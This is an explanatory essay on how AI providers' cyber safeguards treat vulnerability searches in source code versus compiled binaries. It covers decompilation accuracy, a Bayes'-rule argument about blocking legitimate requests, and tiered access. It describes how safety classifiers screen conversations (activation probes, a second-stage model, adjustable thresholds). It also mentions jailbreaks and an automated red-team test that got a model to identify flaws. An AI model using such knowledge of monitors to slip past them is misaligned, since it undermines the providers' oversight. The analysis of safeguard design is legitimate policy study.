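# Source code, binaries and the dual-use line in AI cyber safeguards

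## Why might the type of input reveal a defensive or offensive purpose?

AI models can find security flaws in computer programs, and the companies that sell access to the strongest models restrict this ability. Help with finding flaws is dual use, meaning useful for both protection and harm, because a programmer can repair a known flaw and an intruder can break in through it. A common safeguard is the safety classifier, a separate automated system that screens a model's conversations and blocks some of them. Its only input is the conversation, which usually doesn't show what the user means to do with the answer.

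A developer who can't see a user's purpose can look for a visible feature of the request that tends to go along with it. One such feature is the artifact type, the form of the material a user gives the model, such as source code, a compiled program, a log or a network address. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safeguards let any user search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs because that work is "more commonly used offensively". Judging this approach requires knowing what the two forms are and who tends to have each.

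### One function in two forms

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read and edit. A program called a compiler translates that text into a binary, which contains instructions for a machine. Customers who buy closed software usually receive only the binary, because the vendor keeps the source code private.

MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that asks for a last name and has room for 20 characters. The programmer forgot to check the length, so if a user enters 24 characters, the extra ones overflow into neighbouring memory. This usually crashes the program, but in worse cases, MITRE notes, an outsider can use such an overflow to run unauthorized code.

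In the developer's editor the mistake might look like this:

```
/* Keep the customer's last name for the invoice */
char last_name[20];
copy_text(last_name, typed_name);
```

A reader can learn the purpose from the comment, see the size of 20, and tell from the names that whatever the customer typed goes into that space. A reviewer who knows that `copy_text` does no checking of its own can quickly see that a check is missing. The developer can also find every other use of `copy_text`, add the missing check and rebuild the program.

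Someone who holds only the shipped program starts from a long run of numbers. A decompiler, a tool that turns a binary back into readable code, might render the same lines as:

```
char v1[32];
sub_401A30(v1, a1);
```

The comment is gone, and the names are placeholders generated by the tool. The 20 has become 32, because compilers often round such spaces up and the tool has to infer their size from distances in memory. The check is still missing, but the reader must first work out what `sub_401A30` does and that `a1` holds text from outside. Working out what a program does from its compiled form is called reverse engineering.

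Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, reviewed 405 studies and list what compilation removes or blurs: the names of variables and functions, comments, much of the information about data types, and the clear structure of loops and conditions. Decompilation generally does not recover the original source. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that this is because different source texts can compile to the same binary, so the binary alone cannot show which of them the programmer wrote. Compilation does preserve the program's behaviour, including its flaws. The source and the binary can therefore contain the same vulnerability but differ in how much work it takes to see.

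### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a security policy, whether or not anyone has written that policy down. People do four different things with one:

- Finding it means noticing that the last-name field lacks a length check.
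- Confirming it means establishing that the flaw is real and matters, for instance by entering a long name in a test copy and watching the program crash.
- Fixing it means writing the check, testing it and getting the new version onto the machines that run the program.
- Exploiting it means using the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not allow. The code or input that does this is an exploit.

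Several parties often share the work of fixing a flaw. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a finder discovers the flaw, the vendor validates the report and prepares a patch, and whoever runs the software installs it. An outside coordinator sometimes helps validate the report and organize the response. The sequence does not include exploitation, but validation can come close to it, since a working exploit may be the most convincing proof that a flaw matters. OpenAI sets a boundary between access levels near this point. It considers the version of GPT-5.5 for vetted users sufficient for most defenders' code review, triage and patch validation, and offers more specialized access to those who must "validate exploitability in a controlled environment".

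A model that is good at finding flaws may not be equally good at exploiting them. Anthropic tested its models, with safeguards off, on about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, asking them to find a flaw and then build as much of an exploit as they could. Claude Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of the targets, and the stronger Claude Mythos 5 did so on 80%. But Opus 5 earned the top score, for a complete exploit, on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. This gives developers some reason to allow models to find flaws while blocking them from building exploits.

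The same finding can help both a defender and an attacker. If an input field accepts more text than it has room for, a defender who knows this can see where to add a check, and an attacker can see where to begin. The United States government has a standing procedure for weighing these two uses. The White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, by Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity coordinator, explains how agencies submit newly discovered vulnerabilities to a joint review. Officials then decide whether to tell the vendor, who can patch the flaw, or to withhold the knowledge for a time for intelligence or police work.

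Defenders and attackers differ in what they do after finding a flaw. An attacker benefits only while the flaw stays open, whereas a defender wants to fix it before someone else finds it. In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic agrees with the long-standing view in the security community that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That view is about the overall effect, so it doesn't settle what a particular user will do with a particular flaw.

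### The argument for an artifact rule

The case for letting the form of the input decide runs as follows:

1. A provider can see what a user submits but not what the user intends.
2. The people who hold the source code of closed software are usually those responsible for it.
3. Outsiders usually hold only the binary.
4. So the type of input is evidence of the user's purpose.

Most people in the field would agree that a user's intent is hidden. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could lead to a patch or a break-in. Asking for a reason helps little, because anyone can make up a respectable one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes giving three leading models two requests for identical actions with different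 opening words. All three refused one version and complied with the other.

However, hidden intent favours an artifact rule only if two more conditions hold. The provider must be able to tell source code from a binary, which can be hard because decompilers produce text that resembles source. It must also lack better evidence of intent. Anthropic writes that who is doing the work, and under what authorization, separates legitimate from harmful cases of high-risk professional work such as testing a client's defences by breaking in. A provider that has checked a customer's identity and employer has evidence that it couldn't get from a file format, so the artifact rule makes most sense for customers about whom the provider knows almost nothing.

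Possession of source code suggests responsibility for it only when the code is kept secret. A vendor of closed software shows its source mainly to employees and contractors who work on it, so having the code is a rough sign of responsibility for it, unless it was stolen or leaked. Linder and colleagues point out that a request to scan a private codebase for common flaws may be ordinary defensive testing or "the initial step of a breach". The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that all users may look for vulnerabilities "in your own source code", and the argument relies heavily on the word "own". A classifier can recognize source code, but even a copyright notice at the top of the file cannot establish that the user works for the company it names.

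Open-source software is a hard case because anyone can get the source, so having the code does not show that a person is responsible for it. Axios, in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries when Anthropic's own staff tested it. The testers meant well and did not need to be responsible for the libraries to search them, but an intruder could have downloaded the same files. The problem also extends to closed products. CERT/CC observes that developers often build systems out of components and libraries that others wrote, so a closed product may contain code whose source is public.

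Outsiders generally have only the binary of a closed program that runs on the customer's own machine. (For a web service, they typically have neither the source code nor the binary.) But this doesn't establish that people who have only the binary have bad intentions, since a great many outsiders are defenders. Kohli and colleagues list malware analysts, auditors who check other companies' binaries for vulnerabilities, and engineers who maintain old systems, all of whom work without the original source.

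A person with only a program's binary can have both a reason and a legal right to repair it, as a Belgian dispute shows. In the law firm Slaughter and May's account, the public body SELOR had licensed software from Top System and sought to decompile it when the company did not agree to fix its errors. Top System sued for copyright infringement. On 6 October 2021 the EU's highest court held that lawful purchasers may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it runs, according to Reed Smith's *ECJ Top System ruling grants right to correct software errors*. The case concerned copyright and software errors in general, so it does not establish how often binary analysis serves security.

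Searching binaries for flaws suggests an offensive purpose only if intruders make up a larger share of the people who do it than of those who search source code. This is a claim about proportions, so a single counterexample on either side cannot refute it.

### Shifting the odds and sorting requests

"Input type is evidence of purpose" can mean that a harmful purpose is more likely when the input is a binary. It can also make the stronger claim that a provider can sort individual requests into defensive and offensive by the form of the input. Advocates of an artifact rule could be right about the first claim even if the second is false.

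The arithmetic is that of Bayes' rule. The odds that a request is harmful, once the provider has seen its form, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds(harmful | binary) = odds(harmful) × P(binary | harmful) / P(binary | legitimate)

Take some invented numbers. Out of 10,000 requests to find vulnerabilities, 10 come from people who mean harm. Six in ten of the harmful requests involve a binary, as against one in ten of the legitimate requests. The likelihood ratio for a binary is then 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and the requests divide like this:

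| Input | Legitimate requests | Harmful requests | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 8,991 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Binary | 999 | 6 | 0.60% |

The modest claim holds, since a request with a binary is about 13 times as likely to be harmful as a request with source code. But the rule sorts requests badly. Of the 1,005 requests it would block, 999 are legitimate, and it would let through 4 of the 10 harmful ones. A phrase such as "more commonly used offensively" is therefore true of these binaries only as a comparison with source code, because most searches of them are not attacks.

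A provider could still reasonably adopt the rule on such numbers, because it may consider some mistakes worse than others. Blocking binaries here means refusing about 167 legitimate requests for each harmful one stopped, while blocking source code would mean refusing about 2,248. A provider willing to refuse 500 legitimate requests to stop one harmful one should therefore block binaries and allow source code. Weighing mistakes this way is the best defence of an artifact rule, and it doesn't require the rule to be right about any particular user.

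The defence depends on the real proportions and on how much harm a harmful request does. Linder and colleagues note that the benefits of a model's help add up across many defenders, while a small fraction of attacks causes much of the total harm, so a count of requests can mislead in either direction. They treat the rarity of a request among legitimate users as only a "weak signal" of malice, and suggest that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more. That ratio can also change once a rule is in force. An intruder who learns that safeguards are less strict for source code has a reason to prefer targets whose source is public, whereas a hospital that has only the binary of its scheduling software cannot switch to source code.

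## Which AI policies treat source code and binaries differently?

Anthropic introduced its rule on source code and binaries on 24 July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5. Its earlier rules, for Claude Fable 5, sorted requests mainly by task, and most of them still apply. OpenAI's policy depends more on who the user is, and defenders it has approved get fewer refusals when they reverse engineer binaries.

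### Four categories for Claude Fable 5

In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company announced two versions of one model on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with conservatively tuned safeguards. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that both had returned after US export controls. Anthropic then set out in detail what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, using four categories:

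- Prohibited use is work that offers attackers far more than it offers defenders, such as writing malware, running ransomware or knocking a service offline. The classifiers should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use is work that security professionals do every day but that imitates an attack. It includes developing exploits and penetration testing, which means testing a system's defences by trying to break in. The classifiers should block this too, at least until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
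- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and testing cryptographic protocols for research. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use improves security with little chance of abuse. It includes secure coding, log analysis and malware reverse engineering. The classifiers should not block it, and any blocks are likely to be mistakes.

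These categories describe tasks, and Anthropic admits that the tasks don't divide neatly into offensive and defensive ones. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software to test whether it works. The company prohibits them anyway because they can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks.

Anthropic's safest category includes malware analysis, which is one kind of binary analysis because malware often reaches an analyst as a binary. The four lists mention no other kind of reverse engineering, such as working out what an old payroll program does when its source is lost.

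Anthropic classified vulnerability finding by difficulty. It treated a search as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the flaw, and otherwise as "high-uplift", which it grouped with high-risk work. The company reasoned that a flaw anyone could find is better found and fixed, whereas a flaw that only top experts could otherwise find might give an attacker something new.

A line based on difficulty moves as tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, includes a hypothetical example in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have counted as serious at that time if no other tool could find the flaw, but the same finding would give an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

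Difficulty is also hard to judge during a conversation. When a person asks for a review of 5,000 lines of code, neither they nor the provider knows what flaws it contains, and no one can say whether a flaw was hard to find until the model has found it. A rule based on the form of the input has a practical advantage because the form is visible from the start.

### The exception for source code

Anthropic applied Fable 5's cyber classifier to Opus 5, except that users at every access level, including general access, may search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifier still blocks the same search in compiled binaries. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

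As published, the exception sets no limit on how hard a flaw may be to find. This meaningfully loosens the safeguards, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. The exception also applies regardless of who owns the code. Anthropic writes that the exception will help both software engineers and coding hobbyists, and it calls looking for bugs a core part of developing secure software. It also states a commercial reason, which was to help its coding customers.

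The launch announcement describes scanning binaries as "more likely to be associated with malicious actors". The system card explains that these searches come disproportionately from attackers who have no access to the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search binaries for innocent reasons, but its filters block them as well.

The system card gives no figures on who searches binaries for vulnerabilities or why. Anthropic tested its classifiers on a sample of real vulnerability-finding traffic, graded by a language model. But the tests used the same division between source code and binaries, treating binary searches as leaning towards attackers and source searches as leaning towards defenders. They can therefore show whether the classifiers follow the rule, but not whether its premise is true.

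### How the classifiers screen a conversation

Anthropic screens conversations in two stages. The first uses a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text, and they carry information about what the text concerns. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the calculation is a weighted sum:

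score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score means the conversation resembles the examples labelled as harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and Anthropic can run it on all traffic.

In the second stage, a separate language model examines whatever the probe has flagged. Its judgment and the probe's score together determine whether the conversation is blocked. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks cover everything the main model reads, including files, memory, search results and connected tools. So if a coding agent opens a binary on the user's computer, the classifiers screen its contents even if the user never pasted it into the chat.

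To train the classifiers, Anthropic began with example exchanges that broke its policy, then added jailbreak-like versions of them and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these can enable large-scale abuse.

As Anthropic describes them, both stages use classifiers trained on examples, not a file-format check that allows text files and blocks executables. How the classifiers treat an unusual input depends on how closely it resembles those examples.

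The classifiers also have an adjustable threshold. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests it blocks to be surer of catching dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the policy, and a request to search a payroll program's source code scores 0.3 because its wording resembles an intruder's. A threshold of 0.5 would let the request through and a threshold of 0.2 would block it, although the policy allows it in both cases. A user whose request is blocked therefore can't tell whether the policy forbids it or it falls within the safety margin.

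A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. According to Anthropic, requests that the Opus 5 classifiers flag in its own apps go by default to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Developers who use Opus 5 through the API can turn on the same fallback.

The older model, Opus 4.8, is considerably weaker at this work. In Anthropic's tests of both models on the same open-source projects, it made some progress on 38.5% of targets, about half the share for Opus 5, and completed no exploits. The fallback gives Anthropic another reason to tolerate mistaken blocks, since a defender whom the classifiers wrongly stop can still get help, though it may be of lower quality.

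### The rule in later models

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic extended the exception to Claude Fable 5.1. The system card repeats the rule on binaries and the reason for it. Fable 5.1 is better at cyber tasks than earlier models, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and expected the model's safeguards to trigger more often than Opus 5's.

In a test reported in the same system card, Gray Swan, a security testing company, ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with a single code file that contained a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them, but it produced no working exploits. Anthropic notes that its policy permits those inputs. So for source code, the policy permits finding flaws and some of the work of confirming them, but blocks writing exploits.

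Anthropic also treats source code differently through a product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's codebase for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. Every customer on the company's Enterprise plan can use it, even though it runs on Mythos 5.1, the version of the model that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted users. Anthropic can offer this access because the product limits the model to a set task, so customers can't use the model as they would in an open chat.

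Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic says its cyber safeguards "enforce the same policy as those on Claude Opus 5", so they also distinguish between source code and binaries. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes them as the safeguards it developed for its most capable models. The company again widened the safety margin, this time temporarily, while it works on reducing mistaken blocks, so the same request may get different results on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

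Six days later, Anthropic extended the restrictions to its mid-range line with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Constantin (2026) reported that no earlier Sonnet had shipped with these safeguards, in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*.

Anthropic's treatment of binaries is less explicit for its newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again presents two versions of one model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2. The announcement's introduction describes the safeguards by subject and doesn't mention types of input, so it doesn't show whether the rule on binaries still applies.

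### Two versions of a help page

Anthropic also describes general access on the help page for its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for looser safeguards. The wording changed in autumn 2026.

In the October version, Anthropic said all users could use its models for secure code review, threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), patching known issues, finding vulnerabilities in their own source code, and triaging security alerts. A later version omits threat modelling and finding vulnerabilities in users' own source code. The later page is still dated 6 October, but it mentions Mythos 5.2, so someone must have edited it once that model's existence was public or about to be.

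The page no longer explicitly permits finding vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic may have shortened the text and regard vulnerability finding as part of code review, or it may now want general users to do less. The first explanation seems more likely, because Anthropic announced no such policy change on the page and rewrote the rest of it too. Still, a customer who read only the new version would not learn that looking for vulnerabilities is allowed.

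Neither version of the page mentions binaries. A maintenance engineer could read the whole page without learning that searching a compiled program will probably trigger a block, because that rule appears in the system cards and the launch announcement. The October version requires the source code to be the user's own. The system cards don't include this condition, and their broader wording is probably closer to how the safeguards behave.

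Both versions treat malware analysis more cautiously than the July categories did, which listed malware reverse engineering as benign. In October, Anthropic warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. The later page lists malware analysis under Defense Access, the lowest of three levels of verified access. These versions may still be consistent with the July list, because the policy can allow the work while the safety margin catches some of it. Analysts therefore couldn't count on allowed work going uninterrupted, though verified access makes interruptions rarer.

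The three levels also provide the better access controls that Anthropic said in July it expected to need before allowing high-risk work. Anthropic lists vulnerability triage and validation under Defense Access, and penetration testing and exploit development under Red Team Access. The highest level, Specialized Access, covers authorized testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids. At every level, the company still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent.

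### One binary, two answers

Under the July categories and the exception for source code, Opus 5 is meant to do the following for a user with general access.

| Input | Task | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Fix a flaw that someone has already identified | Allowed |
| Source code | Search for new flaws | Allowed |
| Source code | Build a working exploit | Blocked |
| Binary (suspected malware) | Work out what it does | Allowed, with some interruptions |
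| Binary | Search for flaws | Blocked |
| Binary | Build a working exploit | Blocked |
| Log file | Look for signs of a break-in | Allowed |
| Network address | List the services that a public system offers | Often allowed |
| Network address | Carry out a penetration test | Blocked |

The type of input changes the result for only one task in the table, the search for flaws. Exploit building is off limits whether the user has source code or a binary. Requests to analyze a binary may be allowed or refused, depending on what the user wants to know. The policy therefore depends on both the task and the type of input.

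Suppose a hospital analyst finds a suspicious program on a nurse's computer. If she asks the model what the program does, the policy treats the request as benign. If she asks it to search the hospital's scheduling software for vulnerabilities and has only the binary, the policy blocks the request. Both tasks involve reading compiled instructions and explaining them, and the model might well begin each with the same steps. The classifiers must therefore tell the requests apart by the purpose the conversation reveals, even though a rule about input types was supposed to make this less necessary.

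Some requests fit both a permitted category and a blocked one. Suppose the suspicious program is ransomware, and the analyst asks whether its encryption has a weakness that would let the hospital recover its files. She is reverse engineering malware, which the July list permits, but she is also looking for a flaw in a binary, which the Opus 5 rule blocks. Anthropic's published rules do not specify which category takes precedence.

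### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI opened binary reverse engineering to verified defenders with GPT-5.4-Cyber and continued with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), dated 7 May, sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Standard | General, developer and knowledge work |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | More precise, for verified defenders | Code review, malware analysis, patch validation and similar tasks |
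| GPT-5.5-Cyber (limited preview) | Most permissive, with stronger checks on the user | Authorized penetration testing and other specialized work |

OpenAI reduces refusals for defenders at the middle level on tasks that include vulnerability identification, malware analysis and binary reverse engineering. This list combines work on binaries with work that usually starts from source code. OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. The list suggests that ordinary users may be refused help with reverse engineering a binary, but OpenAI states no general rule that allows work on source code and prohibits work on binaries.

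Anthropic treats a search of a binary as a sign that a user with general access may be an attacker. OpenAI treats reverse engineering as a task that many defenders need, and asks them to verify their identity first. The two policies may be more similar for verified users, because Anthropic also offers to remove blocks on vulnerability research for people it has approved. They differ most for everyone else. Anthropic states explicitly how it treats each type of input, while OpenAI describes its default level only as "standard safeguards".

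OpenAI's levels, like Fable and Mythos, differ mainly in what they permit. OpenAI says it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive about security tasks, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In an example from OpenAI, a user supplies links to a published vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and asks for a program that demonstrates an exploit. The default model refuses and may offer to help detect affected versions instead. With Trusted Access, the model writes a deliberately vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. If the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, the Trusted Access model declines and suggests a safe way to check the user's own systems, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the request.

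The input was a pair of public web links throughout. The answer changed with the user's level of access and the system the exploit would reach. OpenAI expects to broaden access as it gets better at establishing who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether they are authorized.

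## Where does source code end and a binary begin?

Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 needs a clear boundary between source code and binaries. The boundary is clear for a program written in C, but much other software is distributed in forms that are harder to classify. Source code is normally both readable text and the form that people edit, while a binary is normally both a compiler's output and instructions for a machine. When a file has only one property from either pair, the ordinary meanings of "source code" and "binary" may not determine which it is.

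### Forms in between

Some programs ship without being compiled. Python, PHP and shell scripts are usually text files that another program, called an interpreter, reads and runs. A shop that buys an inventory tool written in Python often receives the developer's files with names, comments and structure intact. These files are source code by any definition, even though the shop had no part in developing the tool.

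Websites send JavaScript, which is also text, to every visitor's browser. To make pages load faster, developers often run it through a minifier, which removes comments and spacing and shortens names. The second version below does the same calculation as the first:

```
// Members pay less
function memberPrice(price, discount) { return price - price * discount; }

function a(b,c){return b-b*c}
```

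A reader of the minified version can still follow the arithmetic but can't tell that it concerns prices or members. Minified code is text and contains no machine instructions, so a plain reading would class it as source code. But developers don't edit it; they change the original and run the minifier again.

Compiled Java is hard to classify because it keeps much of the information in the source code. The Java compiler produces bytecode, which contains instructions for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. Bytecode normally keeps the names and types of classes, functions and fields, because the virtual machine uses them to connect the parts of a program. The compiler discards comments and often the names of local variables. Android apps use a similar format, though many developers shorten the names before release.

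Bytecode isn't code for a physical machine, though most people would call it a binary because a compiler made it. Kohli and colleagues studied source recovery for physical processors, so they left out bytecode tools. A reader can also learn more from bytecode than from minified JavaScript, since bytecode compiled from a Java version of the function above would normally keep the name `memberPrice`. A rule that allows the minified JavaScript and blocks the bytecode therefore doesn't match how much of the developer's work a reader can see in each.

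Ordinary binaries also vary widely in how much information about the source code they keep. A compiler can attach debugging information, which includes names, types and a record of which source line produced which instructions. Developers use it to trace crashes and usually strip it before release. Both versions are binaries, but the unstripped one keeps much of what compilation normally removes.

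At the other extreme, the word "binary" also covers files that developers have protected against inspection, for instance by encrypting parts of the program until it runs. Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, in results dated 1 September 2026, tested AI agents on 19 purpose-written programs, compiled in various ways to make 262 test cases. For one malware-style program in C, an agent completed five of six analysis tasks on an unprotected build with the names stripped out, but none of them on six of the eight protected builds.

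Firmware, the software stored in a device such as a router, can contain both text and machine code. A router's firmware image often includes an operating system, compiled programs, plain-text settings and scripts, while a simpler device may need only a single block of machine code. DAPLab, a Columbia University group, lists firmware among the software that ships as binaries. That fits the ordinary meaning of "binary", even if some files inside are readable.

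A container image packages an application with the libraries and settings it needs to run. The image for a clinic's booking service written in Python may hold both Python source and compiled libraries, so the image as a whole is neither source code nor a binary. A provider could classify each file separately, or treat the whole image as a binary if any part of it is one. The clinic would get help with its own Python code only under the first approach.

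Decompiler output is the hardest form to classify because it reads like source code, but a tool generates it from a binary. One argument for counting it as source code would be that it recovers the original, and the strength of that argument depends on how closely the output matches the original code.

### Why decompiled code is an approximation

Besides discarding comments and most names, a compiler often rearranges the program's logic to make it run faster. For example, Kohli and colleagues mention that the compiler may copy a small function into the places that use it, repeat the body of a loop so that the program jumps back less often, and delete code that can't affect the result.

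Even a simple step in compilation can permanently remove meaning. If a developer writes `2 * MONTHS_PER_YEAR`, the compiler does the multiplication and stores 24. A decompiler can recover the 24, but a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it meant two years in months or one day in hours.

Traditional decompilers mark what they can't resolve with placeholders. AI decompilers replace many of these with plausible names, types and structures, which make the code easier to read but may be wrong. Researchers therefore test the output in several ways. One test is recompilability, which Abusabha and Hwang (2026) define in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* as whether a standard compiler accepts the decompiled code without manual repair. A harder test is to run the rebuilt code and compare its results with the original's. The strictest is to check whether the recompiled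 machine code is identical to the original.

Kohli and colleagues applied all three tests. They compiled 500 C functions into 45,000 samples, covering nine types of processor and five levels of optimization, with and without symbols (the names attached to a binary). Agent4Decompile did best of the eight AI methods. Its recovered code compiled and worked with the original calling code in 64% of cases, passed the behaviour tests in 58% and reproduced the machine code in 22%. Removing the symbols made little difference to the best methods' behaviour scores.

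Recovery was much less reliable for languages other than C. In a smaller test of one model's first attempts, 47% of recovered C functions behaved correctly, compared with 1% to 13% for C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada.

Behaviour tests can also miss errors if they try too few inputs. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) automatically generated a wide range of inputs and ran the original and the recovered code on each. They used 291 functions from public code libraries and included Ghidra, a traditional decompiler, for comparison. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Kohli and colleagues.

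| Study | Tool | Compiles | Behaves the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% |
| Kohli and colleagues | SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Ghidra (no AI) | 75% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues | LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | SK2Decompile | 41% | 32% |

LLM4Decompile rewrites Ghidra's output. After rewriting, more functions compiled, but fewer behaved like the original. Ghidra's output usually either worked correctly or failed to compile, which an analyst would notice. LLM4Decompile more often produced code that compiled but behaved incorrectly, which is harder to notice.

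Results also depend heavily on the test set. *SK2Decompile* (2025), which introduced the tool of the same name, reports that about 69% of functions ran correctly on one set of short programming exercises and 60% on another. The tool's success rates were only about half as high in the two later studies.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a small guess going wrong. One function turns a number into a position on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, except for a narrower last band. SK2Decompile used a single variable for both the fixed width of six and the width of the current band. Its version passed all ten tests supplied with the function because none of them reached the last band, but it matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs.

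Such changes can also remove a vulnerability from the recovered code even though the program still contains it. Liu and colleagues tested 287 functions with publicly disclosed flaws, using inputs known to trigger those flaws. Of the 183 functions that compiled after LLM4Decompile rewrote them, 25 no longer crashed when they should have. A hospital that checked only the recovered code could wrongly conclude that its software was safe.

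These figures probably understate what the strongest AI systems can do. Kohli and colleagues ran Agent4Decompile on an open model with 31 billion parameters. Both studies tested individual functions, and neither used a team of agents working on a program for months, an approach hobbyists have tried on commercial games.

### The games that hobbyists rebuilt

Game enthusiasts often aim for a "matching decompilation", which is source code that produces exactly the same bytes as the published game when compiled with the original compiler and settings. According to Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, some want to move old games to new machines or modify them, while others want to preserve code that might otherwise be lost.

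On 15 October 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, and that AI can now speed up the work significantly with guidance, human input and code review. In November, McClure (2026) reported in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other groups had given up too.

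In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes one such project, in which he and several collaborators spent three months using AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). After a month, the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game, and it could start and load maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out some, and an AI reviewer had accepted their explanations without checking them against the original.

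Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original. By October, the agents had produced 99% of the functions, and 83% matched byte for byte. He estimated that the work would cost about €1,200 with subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware.

The check explains much of why AI does so well at this task. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that agents can keep trying for hours without supervision when a program can check whether they have succeeded. It also notes that volunteers had already worked on many of the games in the headlines for five or six years, so AI was often finishing their work. Some projects start from nothing, though. In GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a hobbyist describes matching 51% of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with an AI coding agent.

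A byte-for-byte match shows that the rebuilt code does what the original does, but not that the text is the same. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games. Lewis thinks a good match should also look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written. Even then, the names and layout are reconstructions, but the result may be as useful as the lost source to someone who wants to understand or change the game.

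### Format and provenance

When turning a binary back into readable code took years, having readable code for a closed program was fairly good evidence that someone had received it from the vendor. That evidence weakens as conversion gets easier. Suppose 100 people have readable code for an accounting program, and 95 of them work for its vendor. If 300 customers then rebuild the code from copies they have bought, the share of holders who work for the vendor falls to 95 of 400, or about 24%.

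Having readable code that came from a binary also reveals little about someone's legal position. Koebler says AI-made copies of commercial software are in a copyright grey zone. Heumann's earlier posts about his project have disappeared from his blog, for which he blames "corporate America". By contrast, a hospital that decompiles licensed software to correct errors may be within its rights under the Top System ruling.

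It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of rule. A rule about format depends on what the submitted material is. A rule about provenance depends on where the material came from and what right the user has to it. The two can give different answers:

| Who has what | Format | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's engineer has the company's code | Source code | Responsible for the program |
| A stranger has a stolen copy of that code | Source code | No right to it |
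| The engineer has the finished release | Binary | Responsible for the program |
| A hospital has the release it licensed | Binary | Lawful customer |
| The hospital has decompiled part of the release | Text made from a binary | Lawful customer, with limits on use |
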